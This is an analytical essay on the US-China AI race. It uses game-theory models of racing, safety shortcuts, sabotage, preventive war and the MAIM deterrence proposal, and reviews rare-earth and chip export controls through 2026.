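Rendall and colleagues find that China is not obviously talking or acting, at least in public, as if it were trying to reach superintelligence before the United States. They quote the AI governance researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that American-linked actors have constructed and promoted almost all of the story that China is racing for lasting dominance. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a similar judgement, that the stronger versions of the race story are almost exclusively Western. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that if governments were really racing, they would invest heavily in the most advanced systems, stop researchers from moving between countries and keep companies from publishing their models'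 weights. In 2025 they saw relatively little of this.

These judgements are less independent than they look, because Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also wrote the 2026 paper with one other person, and both works rely on some of the same earlier writing. Public silence is also weak evidence, because a government that feared defeat might prefer to work in secret. There are some signs of greater concern. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* cites a Reuters report that China had told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States, for security reasons. Roussel and colleagues mention that Eddie Wu, who runs the Chinese technology company Alibaba, announced a roadmap to superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion. But Alibaba hopes to make money from AI, so Wu's plans are weak evidence of what the government fears.

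Some American officials have described defeat in much starker terms. Arbel and Tokson quote Vice President Vance's worry that a pause could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." If the leader dreads defeat and the follower doesn't, the model predicts that the follower will hold back while the leader keeps spending, much as Britain did, so the frontier would slow very little.

On balance, the evidence suggests that Chinese leaders saw second place in AI as undesirable but not as a threat to their survival. They most clearly feared depending on foreign chips and software that Washington could cut off. Chip denial makes that fear come true, so it may raise L directly, even if the resulting gap in AI models doesn't alarm them. China's build-up of its own chip industry is a sensible response to that fear, whether or not Beijing hopes to lead in AI.

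American behaviour can also change the penalty for losing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a country that refrains from racing makes its opponents substantially less likely to race. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if the American story of a race takes hold. They add that Washington has sent mixed signals by repeatedly loosening its export controls and allowing Nvidia to ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Beijing could read that as a sign that the United States was not bent on domination, or as a concession that a later president might withdraw.

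## Does a wider lead lower the shared risk of catastrophe?

Total spending on a race can fall while the danger rises. A follower that can't match the leader's spending might cut its budget and still release a system it has barely tested. If that system caused a disaster, the leader would suffer too. The effect of a wider lead on the shared risk of catastrophe therefore depends on which side takes shortcuts and how dangerous those shortcuts are, neither of which can be inferred from total spending.

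### A lead as room for caution

Roussel and colleagues trace the first formal model of this problem to *Racing to the Precipice*, which Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published in 2016. In it, each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Caution slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI works without causing a disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if its rival wins safely, where e is enmity, or how much a team hates to lose.

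Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses a safety level of s, the follower can overtake it by choosing slightly less than s − Δ. The follower's expected payoff is then about s − Δ, compared with s(1 − e) if it lets the leader win, where e is the enmity between the teams. Overtaking is worthwhile only if s is more than Δ/e, so the leader can choose a safety level as high as Δ/e without giving the follower a reason to overtake. At that level, the chance of disaster is 1 − Δ/e. With an enmity of 0.5, the chance is 80% for a lead of 0.1, 50% for 0.25, and zero for 0.5 or more.

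This supports the buffer argument, since every increase in the lead lets the leader be more careful. But in this model the follower can cause a disaster only if it wins, and the higher score always wins, so the follower can't release a half-ready system and hope for luck. Emery-Xu and colleagues modeled a race in which luck can affect who wins and the loser can also cause a disaster. They found that a race becomes more dangerous as the loser's shortcuts matter more relative to the winner's.

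### A follower with something to gamble on

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race in which the state that is behind can take a risk to try to win. Two states are learning about a technology that would give a decisive advantage to whichever first uses it successfully. A state's knowledge can rise from level 1 to level 3, where it can use the technology without risk. Until then, it chooses each period whether to deploy a version now or wait and learn more. The most powerful version it can build has the best chance of winning but also the highest chance of disaster. A state at level 2 can instead deploy a level 1 version, which is weaker but which it understands better.

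Stafford and colleagues illustrate this trade-off between safety and performance with President Eisenhower's decision to let American commanders in Europe use nuclear weapons against a Soviet invasion without first reaching him. This improved the United States' chances of stopping an invasion, but Eisenhower knew it also made an accidental nuclear war more likely.

In the model, a disaster lowers each state's payoff by 1, and losing the race lowers it by e, a loser penalty that is always less than 1. The table gives new solutions to the model's equations for a leader at level 2 and a follower at level 1. Any state that deploys its most powerful version has an 11% chance of causing a disaster, while a level 2 state that deploys a level 1 version has a 1% chance. Each state has a 1% chance per period of moving up a level.

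| Enmity | Chance that a follower's attempt wins | What the follower does | Risk of disaster while it is behind | Risk once it has caught up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% | Waits | 7% | 7% |
| 0.9 | 3% | Deploys | 41% | 7% |
| 0.9 | 0.5% | Waits | 8% | 8% |

The last two columns give the chance that the race eventually ends in disaster. In the second row, each of the follower's attempts is almost four times as likely to cause a disaster as to win. The follower tries anyway because it expects to lose, and losing is nearly as bad as a disaster. If it catches up, it can deploy something equally powerful at much lower risk, and the chance of disaster falls from 41% to 7%.

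Roughly, the follower deploys if e, multiplied by the chance that its attempt ends the race either way, is greater than the chance of disaster. In the second row, that is 0.9 × 14%, or 12.6%, which is more than the 11% chance of disaster. In the third row, the follower's technology is so poor that the figure falls to 10.4%, so it waits. Stafford and colleagues compare this to runners near the end of a race. Those who are level don't want to risk disqualification, and those far behind accept defeat, but those a little way back might cut a corner.

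A leader that expects the follower to gamble may also take more risk, to win before the follower causes a disaster. Safety research can also backfire. In one example with an enmity of 0.3, the follower holds back as long as deploying its most powerful version carries more than about a 17% chance of disaster. Below that, both states deploy their most powerful versions at every stage, so a small safety improvement can raise the overall risk, though a large one still reduces it.

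*Safety Not Guaranteed* is a preliminary draft from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. Its main model has only one size of gap and represents falling further behind only as having a less effective system to deploy. In an extension with no perfectly safe level, a large gap is more dangerous than a small one if enmity is high and crude systems work well, so a follower can be far behind and still be tempted to gamble. With three states and moderate enmity, two leaders and one follower can be safer than either a single leader or a three-way tie.

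### Why the middle is dangerous

The stakes from the earlier examples give a rough version of the follower's calculation. V is again the prize and L the loser penalty. Let D be how much worse a disaster is than losing. A shortcut is worth taking if

added chance of winning × (V + L) > added chance of disaster × D.

With V = 100, L = 60 and D = 400, a shortcut that adds a 10% chance of disaster has an expected loss of 40. It is worth taking only if it raises the chance of winning by more than 40/(100 + 60), or 25 percentage points.

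A shortcut helps a follower only if it works and the follower would otherwise have lost. A follower close behind could probably make a shortcut work, but it has a good chance of winning without one. A follower far behind will lose without a shortcut, but is unlikely to win with one. The table illustrates this with made-up probabilities. It assumes that if the shortcut fails without causing a disaster, the follower returns to the race with the same chance of winning as before.

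| Position | Chance of winning without the shortcut | Chance that the shortcut works | Chance of winning with the shortcut | Added chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 50% | 50% | 70% | 20 points |
| Some way behind | 10% | 40% | 45% | 35 points |
| Far behind | 1% | 10% | 11% | 10 points |

Only the follower some way behind would take the shortcut. Without the loser penalty, the shortcut would have to add at least 40 points to be worth taking, and none of the three would take it.

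But a lead that frightens the follower changes the result. If L rose from 60 to 240, a disaster would be only 220 worse than losing, and the shortcut would have to add only about 6.5 points to be worth taking. All three followers would then take it, even the one far behind.

### When the leader pauses and the follower races

In the race-or-pause model by Roussel and colleagues, each state chooses once. A state that races moves faster, but if it wins, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe, a figure they base on surveys of AI researchers. A state that pauses can still win, and if it does, there is no risk of catastrophe.

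The table shows results from their equations for a race in which the winner takes everything and a catastrophe is twice as bad as a safe win is good. It measures the lead by the leader's chance of winning when both states make the same choice.

| Leader's chance of winning | What happens | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 50–58% | Both pause if they trust each other, otherwise both race | 0 or 15% |
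| 58–85% | Both race | 15% |
| Above 85% | The leader pauses and the follower races | Under 7%, and lower as the lead grows |

When the states are nearly level, the follower has a fair chance of winning even if both pause, so it may accept a mutual pause. As it falls further behind, it gains more by racing while the leader pauses, and the mutual pause breaks down. Once the lead is very large, the leader can pause even while the follower races. Roussel and colleagues call this case "Subversion" because the follower takes advantage of a responsible leader.

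In this case, pausing alone cuts the leader's chance of winning from 85% to about 56%, or to 81% if it started at 95%. The leader pauses because it fears a catastrophe more than it minds a worse chance of winning, whereas the buffer argument usually assumes that a leader can slow down and still win.

The dangerous middle range of leads disappears if the states fear catastrophe enough. If they consider catastrophe 4.5 times as bad as a safe win is good, the follower pauses whenever the leader does, however far behind it is. A leader with more than about a 72% chance of winning then pauses whatever the follower does, so both pause without needing to trust each other. In this version of the model, widening a small lead only makes the race safer.

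The paper is a preprint. Its race ends when one side wins, but Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that the losing state might still build its own AI, which could be unsafe. The figures in the right-hand column would then be too low for every lead, perhaps most of all for large ones, because a follower that keeps racing after losing still has every reason to hurry.

### Does a worse catastrophe deter anyone?

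In all these models, the threat of a bad enough catastrophe discourages racing. Tan (2026) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that this threat may have no effect, because both sides suffer the catastrophe whoever causes it.

Suppose the prize is worth 100, deploying a system costs 10, and any system that either state deploys has a 20% chance of causing a disaster in which each state loses 400. A state that deploys first gets the prize 80% of the time and expects a payoff of 80 − 80 − 10, or −10. If it waits and its rival deploys, it runs the same risk without a chance at the prize and expects −80. So it deploys, even though it expects to end up worse off than if neither had deployed. If each state would lose 800 in a disaster instead, the two payoffs would be −90 and −160, and deploying first would still be better by 70, because the expected loss from the disaster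 is the same whichever state deploys.

Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions under which states deploy AI even though the danger outweighs the prize. The region grows as the potential disaster gets worse, because the danger then outweighs the prize in more cases and states still deploy.

The argument depends on the rival deploying if the first state waits. If neither deployed, both would get zero, which is better than −10. Tan contrasts the race with nuclear deterrence, where a state that holds its fire can expect to avoid the war, so a more destructive war is a stronger deterrent. Tan's model begins once the race is under way and assumes the rival is rushing. A large lead makes that assumption less plausible, because a follower with nothing ready can't deploy. For a while, at least, nobody would deploy if the leader waited.

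The size of the disaster is irrelevant to the follower's choice only if the two states' systems are also equally safe. Suppose the follower has to skip tests to deploy first, which raises its chance of disaster to 40%, while the leader's stays at 20%. The follower then expects 60 − 160 − 10 = −110 from deploying and −80 from waiting, so it waits. If skipping tests raises its risk only to 30%, it expects −60 from deploying, so it deploys. But if a disaster meant a loss of 800 instead of 400, it would expect −180 from deploying and −160 from waiting, so it would wait.

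Unequal safety has the opposite effect on a state that thinks its system is safer than its rival's. Letting a careless rival go first looks worse as the possible disaster gets bigger, so this state has more reason to hurry. Tan calls this extra incentive a "saviour premium" and points to AI executives who say they must stay at the frontier because their competitors would be less careful. Each side can think the other is less careful, and both would then believe that hurrying improves safety.

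### When do firms stop?

A leader may also keep going simply because progress is profitable. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that develop a technology at the same speed until each stops for good. While either is still developing, a disaster could end both firms' profits. A firm wants to stop once a little more progress would raise its profits by a smaller percentage than the chance of disaster it adds.

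If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, the frontier ends up between two points. The lower one is where a firm would stop if its rival had never started, and the upper one is where it would stop if the two were level. With one set of numbers that Fudenberg and Koh use, the lower point is about 1.9 units of progress, with a 44% chance of disaster on the way, and the upper point is about 3.5 units, with a 78% chance. A firm with no serious rival therefore stops much sooner, but it still accepts a nearly one-in-two risk. The firms start level, so the model does not show what a modest head start would do.

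The United States took a shared risk without a close rival when it carried out the first nuclear test. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller realised that a nuclear explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. His calculations turned out to be flawed, but Stafford and colleagues write that some concern remained until the test in July 1945. They attribute the decision to go ahead partly to fear of a German bomb. But Germany had surrendered two months before the test, although the United States was still at war with Japan.

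The second model, from Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), lets firms slow down and speed up again. Safety research advances at a steady pace, and the danger depends on how far the more advanced firm's technology is ahead of that research. If that firm pauses, its existing technology stays dangerous until safety research catches up.

If the risk is low, both firms race. If it is high enough, the leader slows to the pace of safety research, the follower races until it catches up, and then both continue at the safe pace. At risk levels in between, either outcome is possible, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. Slowing down means giving up the whole lead, so the leader does it only if it prefers a safe race between equals to a dangerous race that it is winning.

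In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a firm that races advances by 1 unit per period, safety research advances by half a unit, and the leader is 0.1 units ahead. If the leader expects the follower to slow down too after catching up, slowing down gives the leader an expected total of about 0.37 times its current profit. Racing gives it 0.345 times, so it slows down. If it expects the follower to keep racing after catching up, slowing down gives it only 0.340 times, so it races.

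Under the same equations, a larger lead can make the leader less willing to slow down. If the lead is more than about 0.29, the leader does better to keep racing than to slow down at once, even if the follower would eventually cooperate. If the leader slowed down, the follower would take so long to catch up that the leader would spend most of the valuable early period losing its advantage. For the leader to slow down regardless of the size of its lead, the risk of disaster would have to be higher.

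The two models give different answers because the distant rival in *Racing to Ruin* cannot advance, while the follower in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* keeps advancing. A cap that stopped a follower would resemble the model in *Racing to Ruin*. Controls that only slow the follower are closer to *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, where the leader can be cautious only by giving up some of its lead. Both models assume that the danger comes only from the more advanced firm, so neither covers the risk from a reckless follower.

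The results in both papers also depend on firms being able to see what their rivals are doing. In one version of *Racing to Ruin*, if it takes more than 15 periods on average to notice that a rival has stopped, both firms may race until disaster strikes. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a firm that can hide its latest models for longer can build a bigger lead before its rival responds, so it has more reason to break a joint slowdown.

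### Does a widening lead have to pass through the danger?

Gradually widening a lead doesn't necessarily mean passing through a range where the risk is higher. In *Racing to the Precipice*, any increase in the lead reduces the risk. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a middle range of leads is more dangerous if a catastrophe is twice as bad as a win is good, but not if it is 4.5 times as bad. In the model by Stafford and colleagues, such a range exists only if the follower considers losing almost as bad as a disaster and has a crude system with a real chance of winning.

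If those conditions hold, a gap that grows slowly from nothing will pass through the dangerous range. But a gap already existed when American chip controls began, and Chinese labs are now some months behind. Nobody knows whether that is below, inside or above the dangerous range, because the models' units can't be converted into months. If it is inside, either widening the gap or letting China catch up could reduce the danger. Stafford and colleagues see both as possible in principle, though they would rather reduce the hostility.

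Months may also be the wrong measure of a lead, because the follower's temptation to rush depends on what its own rushed system could do. A lab that stays 12 months behind still improves every year. It could start with no system worth the risk of rushing and later have a crude one that might win, even though the gap is the same. Controls that slow the follower without stopping it might therefore only delay the point at which rushing becomes tempting.

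The speed of the policy also matters. Stafford and colleagues expect that in a race the follower can abandon, effort and corner-cutting would peak around when it is about to give up. Their model doesn't include this, but it is plausible because a last push could still change the outcome then. Gradual controls would keep a follower near that point for longer than sudden ones. But sudden controls would probably frighten it more, and a frightened follower might gamble even when it is much further behind.

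In the model by Stafford and colleagues, more enmity never makes the race safer, however wide the gap. Denying China chips probably increases both the gap and the enmity, since it feeds China's fear of dependence. Gradually tightening chip controls therefore seems more likely to take the race through a dangerous range than widening the lead in a way that China finds less threatening. It is much less certain how dangerous that range would be, because all the evidence comes from models that no one has tested against a real race.

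## What if the follower can sabotage the leader?

Besides giving up or gambling on a half-tested system, a frightened follower can try to set the leader back. Subhasish Chowdhury and Oliver Gürtler's 2015 survey of research on sabotage in contests defines it as a deliberate act that takes effort or resources and damages a rival's chance of winning. This covers both withholding a raw material and attacking a data centre. None of the models so far includes sabotage. It weakens the case for a wide lead, because the gap that discourages a follower from doing research can also make sabotage more attractive.

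### Why front-runners get hit

Edward Lazear brought sabotage into contest theory in 1989, in a paper on office politics. Workers can win a promotion by working harder or by making their colleagues' work worse, and a bigger prize encourages both. Lazear concluded that firms whose workers can sabotage one another should narrow the pay gap between winners and losers. Luis Garicano and Ignacio Palacios-Huerta later tested the effect of a bigger prize in football, where leagues had begun to award three points for a win instead of two. They found that Spanish teams attacked and fouled more but scored no more goals.

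Konrad pointed out in 2000 that sabotage has a free-rider problem, since damage to one contestant helps all the others, including those who did nothing to cause it. Sabotage is therefore most tempting when there are few contestants. In 2003 Kong-Pin Chen showed that the most able contestants attract the most sabotage, so the most able worker may not have the best chance of promotion. In their survey, Chowdhury and Gürtler also conclude that the most able are the main targets, and add that the possibility of sabotage reduces productive effort.

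Suppose a Chinese company with a unit cost of 1.5 competes in a lottery contest against two American companies with unit costs of 1 and 1.25. With a prize of 100, the Chinese company expects to gain 4. If something knocked the weaker American company out, it would expect to gain 16, and if the stronger one dropped out, about 21. The front-runner is the better target, but the surviving American company would gain even more from its removal than the Chinese company, and for free. (Milder sabotage is different. Raising one company's costs by 10% helps the Chinese company slightly more if the victim is the weaker rival.)

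Sabotage is most rewarding in a contest between two states, because the saboteur has only one possible target and no third party shares the benefit. The United States and China are in this position if they see AI as a race between the two of them.

### What parity is worth

In the lottery contest, a follower whose costs are k times the leader's wins with probability 1/(1 + k) and expects to gain V/(1 + k)². Costs affect this gain only through their ratio, so doubling the leader's costs is worth as much to the follower as halving its own. With V = 100, the most the follower would pay to reach parity and the most the leader would pay to prevent it are as follows.

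| Follower's cost relative to the leader's | Follower's expected gain | Value of parity to the follower | Cost of parity to the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | – | – |
| 2 | 11.1 | 13.9 | 19.4 |
| 4 | 4 | 21 | 39 |

The further behind the follower is, the more it would pay for sabotage that levels the race. The leader always loses more from this sabotage than the follower gains, because evenly matched rivals spend more and neither gets that money back. When the follower's costs are double the leader's, both sides would be better off if the leader paid the follower 16 not to sabotage it.

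In the all-pay auction, the follower expects to gain nothing when its costs are double the leader's, and it would still gain nothing if their costs were equal. It therefore has no reason to spend resources on sabotage that only levels the race. Such sabotage would cut the leader's expected gain from 50 to zero, but both sides would use up that 50 by competing harder. To profit, the follower would have to raise the leader's costs above its own. If its own unit cost is 2 and it can push the leader's from 1 to 4, it expects to gain 50.

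Sabotaging the leader to reach parity is therefore worthwhile only if the follower can keep some of what it wins. In the lottery contest it can, because luck softens the competition. If the slightest lead decides the winner, modest sabotage doesn't help the follower, which then has good reason to want something drastic. The expected gain from an even auction is exactly zero only when each side knows how much the other values the prize. When they are unsure, both usually expect some gain, so reaching parity has some value.

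A penalty for losing also gives the follower a reason to stop anyone from winning, even though it doesn't make parity worth anything to the follower in the auction.

### Striking before it is too late

A state with that motive might start a war. In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon asked why states fight, since war is destructive and some settlement should leave both sides better off. One of his answers is that a rising state can't credibly promise not to use its power later. A state that expects to fall permanently behind may then attack while it still has a chance, which scholars call preventive war.

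Suppose two states are dividing something worth 100, of which 10 arrives this year and 90 later. Each would lose 15 by fighting a war, whoever wins. The follower has a 40% chance of winning a war now, so it expects 25 from fighting. By next year its chance will have dropped to 10%. It would then expect to lose more than it gained by fighting, so the leader could ignore its demands. Before then, the leader can hand over at most this year's 10, so the follower fights. Both would prefer a deal that gave the follower 10 now and 20 later, but by then the leader would have no reason to hand over the 20.

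If the follower's chance fell only to 35%, a later war would still be worth 16.5 to it, and the leader would have to concede at least that much. With this year's 10, the follower would get at least 26.5, which is more than it could get by fighting now. As Robert Powell argued in 2006, large, rapid shifts in power are the dangerous ones. This is a reason against sudden chip controls, which looked better than gradual ones when the worry was that the follower would rush out an unsafe system.

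Rendall and colleagues note that states have fought preventive wars when they feared a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage, but they see several reasons why this might not happen over AI. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. An attack might not destroy the rival's programme, and both of the leading countries have nuclear weapons. However, they also point out that the United States risked nuclear war over a shift in the balance of power during the Cuban missile crisis. Fearon and other analysts think that nuclear deterrents would survive even a superintelligence.

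In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written for RAND, an American research organisation, Burdette and Demelash examine whether AI could make war more likely. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, sums up their answer as yes, if people believe in powerful AI. He calls this a trap for anyone who advises governments, since explaining how much AI could change may make an attack more likely. A leader that wants to discourage its rival is in the same trap, because a follower has the strongest motive to attack when it is convinced that it cannot win the race.

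### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposed using this motive to slow the race. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang had bought his newspaper advertisement about the "AI War" weeks earlier. They call the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

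The argument starts from a state that sees a rival approaching superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. The rival could use such a system to dominate everyone else, or lose control of it and endanger everyone. The threatened state can't rely on promises, so it will disable the project before it succeeds. Frontier AI is vulnerable to sabotage because it depends on huge data centres that are hard to hide, laboratories with weak security, and a fragile supply chain for chips. Each side knows this, so neither makes an open bid for dominance.

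In the discouragement argument, the follower holds back because it is behind, whereas under MAIM the leader holds back because it is ahead. *Superintelligence Strategy* states that superpowers "will not accept a large disadvantage in AI capabilities". If that is right, any government can widen its lead only so far before the other side acts.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, stress that MAIM works differently from nuclear deterrence, which threatens to punish an attack that has already happened. MAIM threatens to stop a project before it is finished, so it can work even if nobody can prove who was responsible. They expect it to provide some years in which states could build ways to verify what the others are doing.

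*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), which suggests that a regime of threatened sabotage may be the default, lists as precedents American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme, American cyberattacks on North Korea's, and Allied sabotage of Germany's during the Second World War. In the first two cases a much stronger state attacked a weaker one, and in the third the countries were already at war. None shows a follower in peacetime attacking a stronger nuclear power, which could retaliate far more heavily than Iran could.

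### Could a rival see it coming?

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that a rival's AI progress is hard to detect. Arnold is a critic of Hendrycks, who edits AI Frontiers. Spies can count chips and data centres, but progress also comes from better algorithms, which are much harder to observe. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with a model that had needed far less computing power than they expected. Arnold fears that a government might miss a real breakthrough, or mistake a stockpile of chips meant for ordinary cloud services for a bid for dominance and attack it. He also fears that each side might strike early because it expects the other to.

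A follower may find it easier to monitor the leader than the leader does to monitor it, though. Arnold thinks China has this advantage because American laboratories guard their secrets poorly and an open society is easier to spy on. The same access lets China steal secrets, and the leader can't easily tell whether a spy is checking on its progress or copying its work.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that their proposal at least includes inspections and other transparency measures. This is a fair answer to the charge that MAIM creates the danger, but it doesn't show that a threat based on bad information would restrain anyone.

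### When would a rival act?

A threat of sabotage also needs a trigger, and *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests the point at which AI systems do AI research without human involvement, which it calls an intelligence recursion. *Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objects that such triggers are unclear and hard to monitor. Abecassis also argues that a recursion might reach superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for a rival to respond.

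Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put it at months to years, and that deterrence doesn't need precise lines. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without defining "sufficiently", and nobody has taken down the American power grid. But an outsider would have trouble telling when AI systems stopped needing people to do research, because that change is gradual, unlike a blackout, which everyone would notice immediately.

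Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, goes further and doubts that any single moment will make an attack worthwhile. He expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly across fields, so neither side ever faces a sudden, total disadvantage. If he is right, the follower has less reason to strike, and the leader has less reason to fear a strike. He also believes Chinese experts don't see a moment of profound disadvantage approaching, though he accepts that this could change.

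### Would the threat work?

Mazarr and two RAND colleagues had earlier objected that a state which halts its programme for fear of sabotage loses the programme, which is about what it would lose to sabotage anyway. Suppose success is worth 100, the programme costs 20, and a rival will stop it with probability q. Carrying on is worth (1 − q) × 100 − 20, so the state gives up only if q is above 80%. If sabotage also led to a wider conflict in which the state lost another 100, it would give up if q were above 40%. When sabotage has moderate odds of succeeding, then, the threat deters only because it could lead to a wider conflict.

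Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a determined state might continue despite the threat of sabotage. They argue that the threat would still slow the state down, because protecting a project takes resources from research, and might steer it away from the most alarming methods. A state that kept going would also have shown its intentions.

Mazarr doesn't find the threat credible, since neither country could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. That may overstate what sabotage requires, because delaying one leading project needn't mean destroying a whole industry. His worry about timing is harder to answer. If the first state to reach superintelligence can then block any attack, a leader that is close to it has a reason to speed up. He and his colleagues warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

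MAIM also needs both sides to stay vulnerable. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* says it is stable only if each side can see enough of the other's work and can sabotage it. A wide lead could remove both conditions if the leader used its better AI for defence. *Against racing to AGI* accepts that mutual deterrence would slow both sides, but warns that once projects could resist covert sabotage and cyberattack, only the threat of missiles would remain. Hendrycks and Khoja concede that states with weak AI programmes, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if they lost hope of disrupting rivals or stealing their models. In Stafford and Trager's model, by contrast, a laggard without hope stops racing.

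The buffer argument holds only if the follower doesn't sabotage the leader. Rendall and colleagues point out that Aschenbrenner, in his version of the argument, takes for granted that the United States could reach superintelligence without China starting a preventive war.

### China's rare-earth controls

China has already deliberately raised American costs by peaceful means. It refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, metals used in strong magnets for cars, weapons and industrial machines. On April 4, 2025, two days after President Trump announced steep tariffs on most of the world, China began requiring export licences for seven of these metals and for magnets containing them.

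By May, China's magnet exports were about three quarters lower than a year before, and Ford had closed a plant in Chicago for a week because it was short of magnets. China and the United States reached a deal in London in June. China sped up its licensing, the United States lifted its new restrictions on chip-design software in July, and magnet exports recovered over the summer.

The second round had more to do with chips. On September 29, 2025, the United States extended its export blacklist to companies at least half owned by companies already on it. On October 9 China announced controls on five more metals and on some foreign goods containing Chinese rare earths, with case-by-case reviews for uses in advanced chips and in AI research with possible military applications. Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff. He and Xi met in South Korea on October 30, and each side suspended its new rules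 for a year. China's April licensing system stayed in place.

According to The Straits Times' *US-China rivalry over AI and chips intensifies ahead of Trump-Xi summit*, China agreed not to restrict rare-earth exports as long as the United States didn't raise tariffs to prohibitive levels or expand its control list. In April 2026 China adopted regulations that allow countermeasures against "discriminatory restrictions" by foreign governments, and its commerce ministry warned Congress over a bill to tighten controls on chipmaking tools. Hu Xinyue, an analyst in Singapore, told the newspaper she expected Beijing to keep rare earths mainly as a bargaining chip.

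The rare-earth controls hurt carmakers far more visibly than AI companies, so they are poor evidence that a follower can slow frontier AI this way. They are better evidence that a follower can stop a leader from widening the gap, since Washington suspended a restriction it had introduced a month earlier. But the trade dispute also covered tariffs, so the effect of the rare earths is hard to isolate. The threat may also weaken with use, because it gives the leader a reason to develop its own supply. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to invest $400 million in MP Materials, an American rare-earth producer, and guaranteed it a minimum price for ten years.

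### Is a sabotaged race a slower one?

A follower whose costs are double the leader's can restore parity by doubling the leader's costs, or by threatening to do so until the leader lifts its controls. These two options have very different effects on the speed of the race.

| | Total effort, lottery | Advance of the frontier, lottery | Total effort, auction | Advance of the frontier, auction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
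| Controls double the follower's costs | 44.4 | 22.2 | 50 | 29.2 |
| Sabotage then doubles the leader's costs | 50 | 12.5 | 100 | 33.3 |
| The leader lifts the controls instead | 50 | 25 | 100 | 66.7 |

In the lottery contest, sabotage slows the frontier by almost half while total effort rises. In the auction, sabotage makes the race close again, which speeds up the frontier slightly even though everyone's costs are now high. If the threat of sabotage gets the leader to lift its controls, the frontier moves faster in both models. The October 2025 bargain was a small step in that direction.

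The table excludes spending on sabotage and on defence against it. This spending belongs in total effort because neither side gets it back and both spend it to win the same prize. If each side in the lottery contest spent as much on attack or defence as parity is worth to it, total spending would be about 80, compared with 44 before. A policy meant to reduce spending on the race would have nearly doubled it, and the money would produce less AI.

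Someone who wants to slow the frontier might still call that a success. It is less clear whether this reduces the danger, because a laboratory that loses three months to sabotage might make up the time by cutting its safety tests. The case for spending on defence is stronger. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States prioritise the resilience of its AI industry, and its defences against AI-enabled attack, over winning the race or restricting its pace. Mazarr's plan includes better cybersecurity, protection for power and water systems, and work on keeping AI under control, all of which would be useful whoever was ahead. He would also hide and disperse parts of the AI industry, which would make them harder to attack but leave a nervous rival unsure how far behind it was.

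## What have chip controls done to the race since 2022?

Tencent, one of China's largest technology companies, spent more than twice as much on capital equipment in the first nine months of 2026 as in the whole of 2025. Yet The Straits Times' *Tencent says new US chip curbs won’t hurt cloud revenue* reports that in November the company expected new American rules to slow its next AI model. Spending can rise while progress slows because chip controls make each advance more expensive, so a company may spend more in total and still make fewer advances.

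### From a sales ban to a rental ban

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, issued the first rules on October 7, 2022. They stopped Nvidia from selling its best AI chips to China and restricted sales of the equipment for making such chips. BIS said the rules were meant to limit both what China could buy and what it could manufacture. The chip limits depended partly on how fast a chip could exchange data with others, so Nvidia designed versions with slower connections, the A800 and H800, and kept selling to China.

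BIS closed that gap on October 17, 2023 by limiting processing power instead. It also extended the controls to Chinese companies' branches abroad. Nvidia then designed a much weaker chip for China, the H20. In December 2024 BIS added controls on more chipmaking equipment and on high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to an AI chip's processor (Covington, *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing*, 2024).

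US policy then changed direction several times. In January 2025 the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* reports that the Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule. The administration had halted H20 sales to China in April, but it agreed in July to let them resume and in August asked for 15% of the revenue. In December President Trump said that Nvidia could also sell China the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing power, in return for 25% of the revenue. But according to the Hindustan Times, China has in effect blocked imports of the H200 to push its companies towards domestic chips.

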